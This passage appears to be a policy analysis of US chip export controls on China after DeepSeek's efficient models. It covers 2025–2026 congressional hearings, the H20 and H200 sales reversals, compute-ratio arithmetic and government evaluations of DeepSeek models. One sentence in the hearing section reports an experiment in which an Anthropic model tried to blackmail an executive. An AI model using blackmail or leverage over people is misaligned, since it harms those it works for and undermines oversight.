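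In June 2025, Sydney Kamlager-Dove (D-CA), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Kessler whether Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had signed agreements to keep American technology from being "diverted to or remotely accessed by Chinese entities". Diversion and remote access call for different precautions, since a guard can stop someone from removing a server but not from logging in to it. Kessler said the governments were well aware of American security requirements, which didn't answer her question. When she asked again, he promised trusted operators, physical safeguards and checks on customers.

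She asked about future exports to the Gulf, and Nimitz Tech's summary includes no questions about the Chinese companies already renting chips in Southeast Asia. In his opening statement, Huizenga mentioned theft and the use of loopholes in the same sentence, but did not say that Chinese companies could use some of those loopholes legally.

By April 2026, the Select Committee distinguished the two more clearly, listing cloud access under what China can buy and smuggling under what it "must steal". It slightly overstated the gap in the rules by calling restrictions on cloud access "non-existent". It recommended the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of a chip as it controls an export. The December 2026 defense package addressed remote access through another measure, the AI Overwatch Act. According to Faisal, that act includes language aimed at Chinese companies'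 remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers.

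## What an efficient Chinese model meant for export controls: the Select Committee hearing of June 2025

If a Chinese company can build a strong model with few chips, limiting its chip supply may achieve less, or it may achieve just as much because American companies can apply the same methods to far more chips. The Select Committee held a hearing on AI competition with China on 25 June 2025, but no member asked which of these was true. Members and witnesses gave several answers during the year, and they disagreed more about what DeepSeek would have done under different rules than about what it had done. A US government estimate put the American lead at about eight months in spring 2026, about the same as most estimates for early 2025.

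### The hearing of 25 June

The hearing had three witnesses. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and runs its policy work. Thomas Mahnken heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. Mark Beall, who helped set up the Pentagon's AI center, handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Fourteen members ask questions in the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), but only three mention DeepSeek by name.

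Much of the hearing concerned superintelligence, jobs and electricity. Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* to warn about AI that escapes human control, and Neal Dunn (R-FL) asked about an experiment in which an Anthropic model had tried to blackmail an executive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes a description of the hearing as "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas.

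Krishnamoorthi said his committee had "uncovered" that DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips, although DeepSeek had named the H800 in its technical report months earlier. In the most direct question about chips, he then asked Clark to agree that the United States shouldn't sell China "our highest-end chips". Clark agreed, saying that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute". Krishnamoorthi also answered Nvidia's warnings about its growth with a chart showing that the company's revenue had risen sharply since the controls began.

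The chart shows that Nvidia prospered despite the controls, but they may still have cost it money. Allen had made a better argument in April, when he said, according to Hendrix and Lennett's transcript, that five buyers were waiting for every chip Nvidia could get made, so a chip withheld from China would go to someone else. Anthropic is one of those buyers and competes with DeepSeek, which is a reason to check Clark's arguments but not to dismiss them.

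Moolenaar asked Clark whether keeping chips from China also held back the spread of American technology in other countries. Clark saw no conflict. He wanted to stop direct sales to China while American cloud companies expanded abroad, with enough security to avoid "accidentally selling compute to our rivals".

Moolenaar also asked Mahnken what the Cold War could teach about controls. Mahnken said that controls on nuclear weapons had worked fairly well because only a few people held a well-defined set of materials and know-how. He called export controls "extremely important" but expected China to improve anyway. His comparison suits chips much better than it suits the methods behind DeepSeek's efficiency, because very few companies can make an advanced chip, while anyone can read about those methods in the V3 paper.

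Ritchie Torres (D-NY) asked whether the 2022 controls had a fatal flaw, because he had heard that the chips China could buy had less computing power but "more memory bandwidth than the best GPUs". Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads from its memory. Torres was describing the H20, whose memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. But Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the October 2023 rule, and the flaw in the 2022 rule was its test of link speed between chips. Clark didn't correct Torres or answer his question, but said the Commerce Department needed more technical staff.

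Ashley Hinson (R-IA) said that Chinese laboratories "are simply not competing" but replicating American work, citing DeepSeek as an example. She also praised the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule as a return to a "protective posture", although the rule would have added restrictions on chip sales. When she asked about espionage and leaks, Beall replied that DeepSeek was "our Sputnik moment" and that export controls always have "a lagging effect". He said chips kept flowing to China after 2022 because the government was slow to enforce its rules. Slow enforcement explains smuggled H100s, but not the H800s that Nvidia sold lawfully.

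Beall asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved in April, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls*. He also asked Congress to decide when a model becomes too dangerous to publish. He argued that chip controls and open-weight models work "at cross purposes", because a Chinese company can download an American model and use its limited chips to improve it.

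### What people concluded from DeepSeek's efficiency

Warren and Hawley had called DeepSeek an export-control failure in February, and Moolenaar reached the same practical conclusion in June when he called for "airtight" controls. The best argument for this view is that efficiency makes every gap more damaging. If a developer gets five times as much from each chip, 10,000 smuggled H100s become as useful as 50,000 were before. Buyers also stocked up each time Washington hesitated. But "airtight" is a hard standard to meet, because DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, and a system that catches nearly every illegal shipment could still miss that many.

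Allen, Fist and Amodei thought the controls worked, but with a delay. Allen told the Science subcommittee that DeepSeek's progress reflected "the lagging impact of the poor design" of the first rules. He saw the same mistake in the controls on high-bandwidth memory. The Biden administration let its plans for them become known in July 2024 but did not act until December, and by his account Huawei used the time to build a stockpile that would last for years. He said officials had argued over whether to impose the controls without warning or not at all, and had settled on imposing them after the plans were known.

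Allen also said the gap looked so small in January 2025 because American progress comes in steps and DeepSeek had caught up on "the flat part of the stair". He expected the next step to come from Nvidia's Blackwell chips and models such as GPT-5, and hoped the controls would keep China from taking it.

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay Amodei published in late January 2025, gave the fullest version of this view. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same amount or more to get a better model, rather than buying fewer chips, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that this would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. On this view, the controls would matter when a developer needed a hundred times as many chips as the few tens of thousands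 DeepSeek had.

This argument gives the best account of the chips, but it is hard to test because its defenders can attribute any Chinese success to old stock. None of them said when that excuse would no longer hold. Amodei came closest, writing in a footnote that he expected the gap in computing power to "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centers.

Thierer thought containment was the wrong strategy. He told the Science subcommittee that the United States was "not going to bottle up all Chinese AI advances", and pointed out that Alibaba, Tencent and the startup Manus had all released strong systems within two months of R1. The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* lists his alternatives, including more open-source AI, more energy, more skilled immigrants and a national framework to replace a patchwork of state laws. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls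 on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently.

This is partly right. DeepSeek wrote special software to cope with the H800's slow links, and would have had little reason to do so with unrestricted H100s. But American laboratories with plenty of chips had also adopted 8-bit training and mixture-of-experts designs, so scarcity can't be the only cause. Amodei denied that it was even the main one and credited "very talented engineers". Thierer's evidence also shows only that controls had not stopped China by early 2025, and few of their supporters had promised that they would. Most of his proposals would work equally well with or without controls. He and Beall disagreed mainly over open weights, which Thierer wanted the government to embrace and Beall wanted it to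 consider restricting.

Lofgren called controls "necessary, but they're insufficient", and also wanted cooperation from allies and money for research. She told the April hearing that American controls achieve little if foreign companies can sell China the equivalent. She cited a report that the Dutch company ASML would build a chip factory in China, but ASML makes chipmaking machines, not chips, and she was apparently thinking of a repair center it had planned in Beijing. Her general point was still sound, and Allen agreed that without matching controls from Japan and the Netherlands, the cost of the policy "goes way up" and its effect "goes way down". Kamlager-Dove's questions to Kessler on 12 June about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fit the same view, since controls on exports to the Gulf depend on what governments there do with the chips.

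The case for research funding is less straightforward. Lofgren cited Andrew Barto, who won the Turing Award for reinforcement learning research partly funded by the National Science Foundation. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1. Published research helps every country that can use it, so more funding doesn't by itself widen a country's lead. Funding also trains people, many of whom stay in the United States. Allen considered DeepSeek's people the most impressive part of its achievement because, by his account, none of its technical staff had studied at an American university or worked for an American company.

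### A fivefold gain and a tenfold advantage

Amodei gives a simple numerical illustration that helps check the argument that efficiency leaves the American advantage intact. A $1 million model might solve 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent, so each tenfold increase in training spending adds 20 percentage points.

Suppose that an American company has $100 million of computing power and a Chinese company has $10 million. Then someone finds a method that makes training five times as efficient. A company that adopts it gets results that would previously have cost five times as much, which on this scale adds 14 points:

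| Who uses the method | American company's effective compute | Chinese company's effective compute | Ratio | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million | $10 million | 10 to 1 | 60% and 40% |
| Both | $500 million | $50 million | 10 to 1 | 74% and 54% |
| Only the Chinese company | $100 million | $50 million | 2 to 1 | 60% and 54% |
| Only the American company | $500 million | $10 million | 50 to 1 | 74% and 40% |

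When both companies adopt the method, the ratio stays at ten to one and the lead stays at 20 points. DeepSeek's decision to publish mattered so much because keeping a fivefold gain to itself would have cut the American lead from 20 points to six.

The example assumes that the method was new to both companies, but Allen had written that American firms already knew some of DeepSeek's improvements and had kept them private. For those methods, the starting point was the last row of the table, where the American lead is 34 points. DeepSeek's discovery then cut that lead to 20, and publishing it gave the leading American companies nothing new. Some gains also transfer badly, since software that works around slow links does little for a company with fast ones.

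Diminishing returns can shrink the lead even when the ratio of computing power stays the same. Amodei's straight line can't continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100 percent of the tasks. Suppose a model's odds of solving a task rise in proportion to its computing power. If the Chinese model has even odds, it solves 50 percent of the tasks, while the American model has odds of ten to one and solves 91 percent. After both adopt the fivefold gain, the odds are five to one and fifty to one, and the models solve 83 and 98 percent. The American lead has fallen from 41 points to 15, a gap most users would hardly notice.

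The argument has a more serious problem when a danger begins at a fixed level of capability. Suppose that a model becomes useful for designing a biological weapon once it can solve half of the tasks in the table. The Chinese company's model solved 40 percent before the gain and solves 54 percent after it. The American company is still 20 points ahead, but the Chinese company's model is now useful for designing such a weapon. For dangers of this kind, controls can delay access to the capability but can't prevent it while efficiency keeps improving.

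Chips still matter after a country crosses the threshold, because they limit how many copies of the model it can run. For example, a government with ten times the chips can have ten times as many AI agents searching for weaknesses in software. That is a large advantage in cyber operations or research, but it doesn't help much against a danger that needs only one copy.

A steady ratio also gives a steady lead in time, provided that both sides improve at the same rate:

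lead in years = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Faster progress shortens the stronger side's lead in time, even when the ratio of compute between the two sides doesn't change. If one side has ten times the other's compute and efficiency improves fourfold a year, the weaker side reaches the stronger side's present level in about 20 months. If both sides also acquire two and a half times as many chips each year, their effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the weaker side reaches that level in 12 months.

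A ten-to-one ratio was roughly right for some comparisons in 2025 and too high for others. In January Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek's reported 50,000. In April Allen put the largest American cluster, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, at 200,000 H100s, four times DeepSeek's reported total. But most of DeepSeek's chips were reportedly H20s, which do only about 15 percent as many calculations per second as H100s, so xAI's advantage in raw training power was nearer eight to one. That spring Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large clusters it could identify, and China 15 percent. With tenfold yearly growth, that five-to-one ratio would amount to a lead of about eight months.

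### The founder's remark about chips

People who thought the controls were working often quoted Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. In 2024 he told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been the company's problem, but the American embargo on advanced chips was. Fist took the quotation from a translation in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and Huizenga also used versions of it.

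Liang's claim became stronger as people repeated it. He had compared chips with funding. Allen told the Science subcommittee that Liang had ranked export controls above talent as well, but the quoted sentence doesn't include that comparison. Fist went further in his spoken testimony, saying that by Liang's own account access to American chips was "the only thing holding them back".

Liang's remark is reasonable evidence that the controls caused DeepSeek trouble, since he was in a position to know and wasn't speaking to American officials. But he made it in mid-2024, and DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within about six months. The remark is consistent both with the argument from supporters of controls that he would have built something better with more chips and with the skeptics' argument that the embargo didn't stop him.

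The embargo also may not have caused all of DeepSeek's chip shortage. Clark told the Select Committee that every leading AI company had underestimated its need for computing power for two and a half years, and no embargo applied to those companies. Amodei didn't think DeepSeek was "substantially more resource-constrained" than its American rivals, which is hard to reconcile with how Allen and Fist used the remark. They could all be right if DeepSeek had enough chips for R1 but not for what Liang wanted to build next.

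Liang's other claim is now out of date. DeepSeek later sought outside investors, and The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* records his answers to their questions. One investor asked about the hardest technical problem in getting models to keep learning after training, and Liang said nobody in the world had found a method that really worked. More chips might help him look for one, but the problem he described was a lack of knowledge rather than hardware.

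### How far ahead the United States was

Estimates of the American lead in 2025 ranged from three months to several years, mostly because people were measuring different things:

| Figure | Source | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, in March | His judgment of some core technologies |
| About 6 months | Allen and Fist, at the April hearing | When comparable models came out |
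| About 6 months | Clark, in June | Anthropic's tests of security-related skills |
| About 8 months | Fist, in written testimony | Time since Anthropic reportedly finished training a comparable model |
| 7 to 10 months | Amodei, in January | Time between the training of two comparable models |
| 2 years | Fist, at the April hearing | The best chips China could legally buy |
| "Multiple years" | Clark, in June | The ability to manufacture advanced chips |

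Clark also told the June hearing that "extremely powerful systems" would arrive within about 18 months. This was a forecast of when companies would build them, not an estimate of how far China lagged behind.

The estimates for models agree more closely than they seem to. Fist and Amodei both compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, six months before V3. The gap is about eight months if measured from when Anthropic finished training the model. But the estimates are not independent. Fist cited Amodei's essay for the training date, and Clark, who works for Amodei, compared the original R1 with the same Claude model. Much of what Congress heard about the gap was therefore based on Anthropic's assessment of its own product.

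Clark gave the most evidence, though only in writing. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) reports tests of the original R1 and of an update that DeepSeek released in May 2025. In one test, a model had to rewrite code so that another AI model would train faster. The original R1 achieved a median speedup of 0.4 percent and the updated version 8.5 percent. A Claude model from October 2024 achieved 26 percent, and Anthropic's best model from May 2025 achieved 200 percent. On this test, the updated R1 was well behind a model seven months older, so "about 6 months" understated DeepSeek's lag.

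The biology results were similar. On tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100, while a Claude model released the same month scored more than 80. But on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons, both versions of R1 beat the newest Claude models. Clark called this an exception, but it shows why a single estimate of the gap in months can mislead a government worried about one particular danger.

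Fist's two-year figure for hardware depended on American law as much as on technology, because he based it on the best chips that China could legally buy. On 8 April, these included the H20. The government restricted the H20 the next day, which would have changed the figure even though Chinese companies still had the same chips. The figure also leaves out the number of chips, which matters at least as much as their quality for training a large model.

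Members sometimes combined these measures. At the April hearing, McCormick said China was "anywhere from six months to two years behind us", merging Fist's separate figures for models and chips into one range. Subramanyam had asked all four witnesses whether China had already overtaken the United States. Thierer called the race neck and neck, while Allen and Fist said America was ahead. Subramanyam said he agreed with much of what he had heard and concluded that the countries were "neck and neck right now".

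At the Select Committee's hearing in June, no member asked Clark about his six-month estimate or the tests behind it.

### What later tests found

In September 2025, the US government published its own tests of DeepSeek's models, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This was roughly what Fist had asked for in April, when he said that Washington had relied on DeepSeek's account of its own abilities. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model outperformed DeepSeek's best on almost all of them and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks.

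CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less to use, on average, than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. This finding concerns the cost of running models and has no bearing on the $5.6 million training figure, but it undercut the common belief that DeepSeek was always cheaper. Lutnick, by then Commerce Secretary, said the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". The announcement did not estimate the gap in months, and it reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

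CAISI (2026) estimated the gap between American and Chinese models in months when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a method from school examinations to work out each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and CAISI found that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about that long.

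An eight-month gap can mean a large difference in ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, and V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so a 460-point lead multiplies them by about 12. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The gap varied greatly between subjects:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
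|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics scores look like a case of diminishing returns, because both models are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate them. The choice of tests also explains why V4 looked about as good as two-month-old American models in DeepSeek's own results. CAISI's estimate is better because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the scores and included some that are not public, which are harder for a developer to prepare for.

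V4 cost less to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and up to 41 percent more on the other two. DeepSeek had therefore reversed the previous year's result on price, but it was still about as far behind in ability.

A steady lead of around eight months doesn't fully fit any of the strategies. China hadn't caught up, as it might have if the controls had failed. But Allen had hoped the controls would keep China from making the advance that GPT-5 represented, and DeepSeek made it eight months later. The controls also may not have produced the lead, because American companies had more money and could keep their best methods private. The controls kept changing too, and Washington began licensing H20 sales in 2025. DeepSeek reportedly trained its latest model on banned Blackwell chips.

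Chinese computing power is harder to measure than model performance. Amodei had written in January 2025 that the great question for 2026 and 2027 was whether China could get "millions of chips". Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, made up about a third of China's total, which implies that China already had the equivalent of about two million H100s. However, many companies shared these chips, and none could use them all for one model.

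Amodei had also doubted that smuggling could reach that scale, writing that traders could hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. At the Super Micro price of roughly $31,000 each, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would have cost about $14 billion over two years.

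## The dispute over selling H20 and H200 chips to China

While members of Congress debated what DeepSeek's efficiency meant for export controls, the administration was deciding which Nvidia chips Chinese companies could buy. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July and approved the much stronger H200 in December. Members of both parties objected to the sales, and they were mostly right about how useful the H20 was. But by December 2026 the Chinese government had limited the sales more than Congress had, by keeping most of the chips out.

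### What the H20 is good for

To generate each token, a chip running a language model has to read every parameter the model uses from memory. With a single user, the chip spends nearly all its time reading rather than calculating. The October 2023 rule limited how fast chips could calculate but not how fast they could read memory, so Nvidia could still give the H20 fast memory.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
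|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory speed | 4.0 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second | 4.8 TB per second |
| Fastest writing speed for one user | 57 tokens per second | 48 tokens per second | 69 tokens per second |
| Long conversations it can hold at once | 7 | 3 | 21 |

The last two rows are theoretical limits for a model like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, stored at one byte per parameter. An H20 can read those 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second. The H100 calculates almost seven times as fast but is limited to 48 tokens a second.

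The chip also has to store a running record of each conversation. For this model, a 10,000-token conversation takes about 3.3 gigabytes. After loading the model, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left and an H20 has 26. Reasoning models such as R1 often write thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes the records longer and memory more valuable.

The H20 is weak at serving many people at once, because a chip can read the parameters once for the whole group but has to calculate separately for each person. In this example, the H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295, provided their conversations are short enough to fit in memory. DeepSeek's models compress their records of each conversation, so more users fit and the H20's computing limit matters sooner. The H20 is also slow at reading long prompts and at most kinds of training. The H200, which combines the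 H100's processor with more and faster memory, is better than the H20 at everything.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked the White House to consider controlling the H20 in late January 2025, and Warren and Hawley explained why a few days later. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, they stressed inference and argued that access to the H20 would determine how quickly China could use AI in its military and surveillance. This was a good argument, and they made it early, but they didn't mention memory or reasoning models, although R1, the subject of their letter, was the best example they could have given. Torres got closer to the mechanism in June when he asked about memory bandwidth, though he blamed the wrong rule.

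Moolenaar made a fuller case in his 18 July letter to Lutnick. He correctly called the H20 a "cost-effective and powerful AI inference chip". He also wrote that it "far surpasses China's indigenous capability", which was only partly true. The H20's memory was about a quarter faster than that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Nvidia's software was much better, but the 910C could do about 780 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, five times as many as the H20.

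Moolenaar's argument would have been stronger if he had compared quantities. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in one quarter in early 2025. At $12,000 to $15,000 each, that is more than 300,000 chips, while Kessler expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 in a year. The H20 mattered to China mainly because Nvidia could deliver so many. The weakest part of Moolenaar's letter was the claim that H20s had directly enabled R1, which DeepSeek's later figures did not support.

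### The reversals of 2025

The April license requirement cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. On 14 July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licenses after all. Lutnick defended the decision on television the next day and linked it to a trade agreement on Chinese rare-earth magnets. He said Nvidia would not sell China any of its three best chips, and that the idea was to sell enough that Chinese developers got "addicted to the American technology stack".

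Lutnick's ranking was fair for calculation speed, but the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which made the chip worth arguing about. His assurance lasted less than five months. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) described the H200 as the company's second-most advanced AI chip.

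In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Krishnamoorthi said the deal signaled to China and America's allies that national security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Moolenaar objected that the deal gave the government a reason to approve sales that would improve China's AI. He had a point, because an agency that earns money from a license can no longer judge the application on security alone.

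The deal was also legally doubtful. The 2018 export-control law bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports from any state. For the H200, the administration raised its share to 25 percent and collected it as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government can charge the tariff when they enter the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This looks much more like an ordinary import duty, although the chips enter the United States only to be re-exported.

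BIS set out the other conditions in a rule of 13 January 2026. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers buy. According to the House Select Committee on China, the remaining requirements are certification that there is enough supply and factory capacity, checks on customers and remote users, and independent testing in the United States. Testing can confirm what a chip does before it is exported, but BIS still depends largely on exporters and buyers to tell it who uses the chip afterwards.

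### The case for selling

Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA platform, and switching to another company's chips takes work. In arguing for sales to China, Jensen Huang said that a large share of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that if they build on CUDA, their models will run best on American hardware wherever people use them. He argued that other countries may follow if Chinese researchers have to build on Huawei's software. In April 2026 he told a podcast that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

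David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that without competition from Nvidia, Huawei would have the whole Chinese market to itself and could use the profits to improve its chips and sell them abroad. In his view, letting Nvidia sell an older, weaker chip would reduce those profits without giving China the best American technology. Lutnick made the same argument more bluntly in his remark about addiction.

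Huang also argued that revenue from China, a market he had put at about $50 billion a year, paid for American research and jobs. In December 2025 he added that the United States couldn't keep offering China degraded chips, because Chinese buyers would no longer accept them. This was probably true of the H20 by then, but it undercut Sacks's argument, which had depended on selling China chips much worse than Nvidia's best.

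These arguments are strong if Chinese companies would otherwise buy Huawei chips. But if Huawei is already selling everything it can make, as Kessler's June 2025 figures suggested, they are much weaker, because Nvidia's chips would add to China's computing power without taking any business from Huawei.

### How members answered

Huang met Trump and Republican senators on 3 December 2025, five days before the H200 announcement (Fortune, 2025). Senator John Kennedy (R-LA) was not persuaded. He said he didn't blame Huang for wanting to make money, but if the goal was objective advice on selling technology to China, "he's not it" (Brown, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*). Democrats on the Banking Committee were not invited. Warren wanted Huang to explain in public why Nvidia favored Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed the same chips.

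Moolenaar replied to the H200 decision on 12 December in a letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP. He wrote that progress in AI depends on "aggregate computing power – not theoretical per-chip efficiency". This was a better argument than his July one because it covers both chips and can be tested with numbers. Beijing later approved purchases that could have brought in more than 400,000 H200s. They would have added about a fifth to the two million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025, and would have been equal to about two and a half years of Huawei's output at Kessler's rate.

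In the same letter, Moolenaar called Trump's export controls "highly effective" in securing the American lead, though eight months earlier his committee had presented DeepSeek as proof that the controls had serious gaps. He also asked the Commerce Department to explain the analysis behind the H200 decision, according to a release from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The request was useful because the administration had published no estimate of how much business Huawei would lose.

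The House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the arguments for sales on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS issued its rule. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, responded to the claim that China's chips were improving so quickly that controls had become pointless. Pottinger (2026) called the shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States" in AI. He pointed out that Huang had said in November that China would win the AI race, then changed this to China being "nanoseconds behind". He thought Chinese leaders and developers were much less confident.

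Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, made the argument about scarcity in his opening statement, which American Compass published. He said that sending chips to China would help its technology industry and "also hamper ours". According to MeriTalk, he also said that a country's total computing power was fast becoming its technological capability, economic and military. Allen had made much the same argument to the Science subcommittee in April 2025.

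The Select Committee added in its April 2026 report that TSMC's advanced packaging lines, which join processors to their memory, were already a bottleneck, and that all three major makers of high-bandwidth memory had warned that demand in 2026 would exceed supply. The scarcity argument against selling H200s is strong because it doesn't depend on guessing what the Chinese military will do with the chips. It also counters Huang's point about research funding, since Nvidia could use the same capacity to make chips for American customers. The argument is weaker against selling the H20s that Nvidia already had in stock in April 2025, for which there was little US demand.

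Members at the January hearing also asked whether licensing could keep the chips away from the Chinese military, and what the 25 percent charge did for security. The source for this, Citizen Portal's *House Foreign Affairs hearing* (2026), is a machine-written summary that gets several names wrong, so it is a poor guide to the quality of their questions.

### How many chips China bought

Beijing began discouraging purchases within weeks of the July reversal. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, such as the Chip Security Act. Most of the bill's supporters also opposed selling the H20 to China. Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the chip, and reportedly took offense at Lutnick's remarks about addiction.

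Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The U.S. government's 15 percent share of that would have been $7.5 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that large orders had not come in, partly because of geopolitics and partly because of Chinese competition. The Chinese government had understood Lutnick's plan to keep Chinese developers dependent and stood in its way.

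The H200 was more attractive to Chinese companies than the H20 because they had little trouble finding slower chips for inference but still wanted better ones for training. According to the Select Committee, they trained their most advanced models on American chips in foreign data centers and used Chinese chips mainly for less demanding inference. By 2026, Warren and Hawley's argument about the H20 no longer covered the main concern, because the H200 would help China train new models as well as run existing ones.

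Beijing still let the H200 in slowly:

| Date | Evidence on H200 sales |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Beijing approves purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance |
| 14 July 2026 | Kessler tells the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports so far are "minimal" |
| August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent receive their first deliveries |
| August to October 2026 | Nvidia sells China $2.4 billion of licensed chips |
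| Early November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them |

Kessler's statement, reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), was the first official confirmation that any H200s had gone to China. The small number he described included shipments to Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). By then BIS had approved about $10 billion of licenses, according to Legis1 (2026). The gap between approvals and shipments suggests that Washington was no longer the main obstacle.

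Kessler told members in June 2025 that DeepSeek and other Chinese advances showed the need for stronger controls. In 2026 he pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. His prepared statement for the July 2026 hearing, which was about his budget, didn't mention the H200 (Kessler, 2026). Gregory Meeks (D-NY), the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the use of export controls as leverage in trade talks. The same criticism applied to the July 2025 decision, which Lutnick had openly tied to magnets.

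American licenses reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 H200s. But James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

The estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At roughly $30,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion in those accounts would buy about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not have counted all the chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high. If the estimate is right, the chips had used up scarce memory and packaging without yet helping developers in the United States or China.

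Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, didn't explain why shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. One possible reason was a new BIS rule that took effect two days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also adds a license requirement for sending such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A Chinese company could no longer count on using its American chips in a neighboring country. But the rule concerned chips outside China, and Beijing's import limits are at least as likely to explain the halt.

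### What happened to Huawei's market

Huawei gained the protected market that Sacks had wanted to deny it, even though Washington had offered Chinese companies an alternative. James found that Chinese chips dominated sales in China by August 2026. Supporters of licensed sales could plausibly argue that Washington waited too long, and that Chinese buyers would have been more willing to stay with Nvidia if Washington had never blocked the H20. But Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before April 2025, and Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was turning down American chips because it wanted to be independent.

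Market share is also a poor measure of chip quality. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that China's best chips were falling further behind America's, and he gave American and allied export controls much of the credit (Feith, 2026). Huawei could be falling behind technically and still win nearly all the orders in China, because its customers there had few other legal choices.

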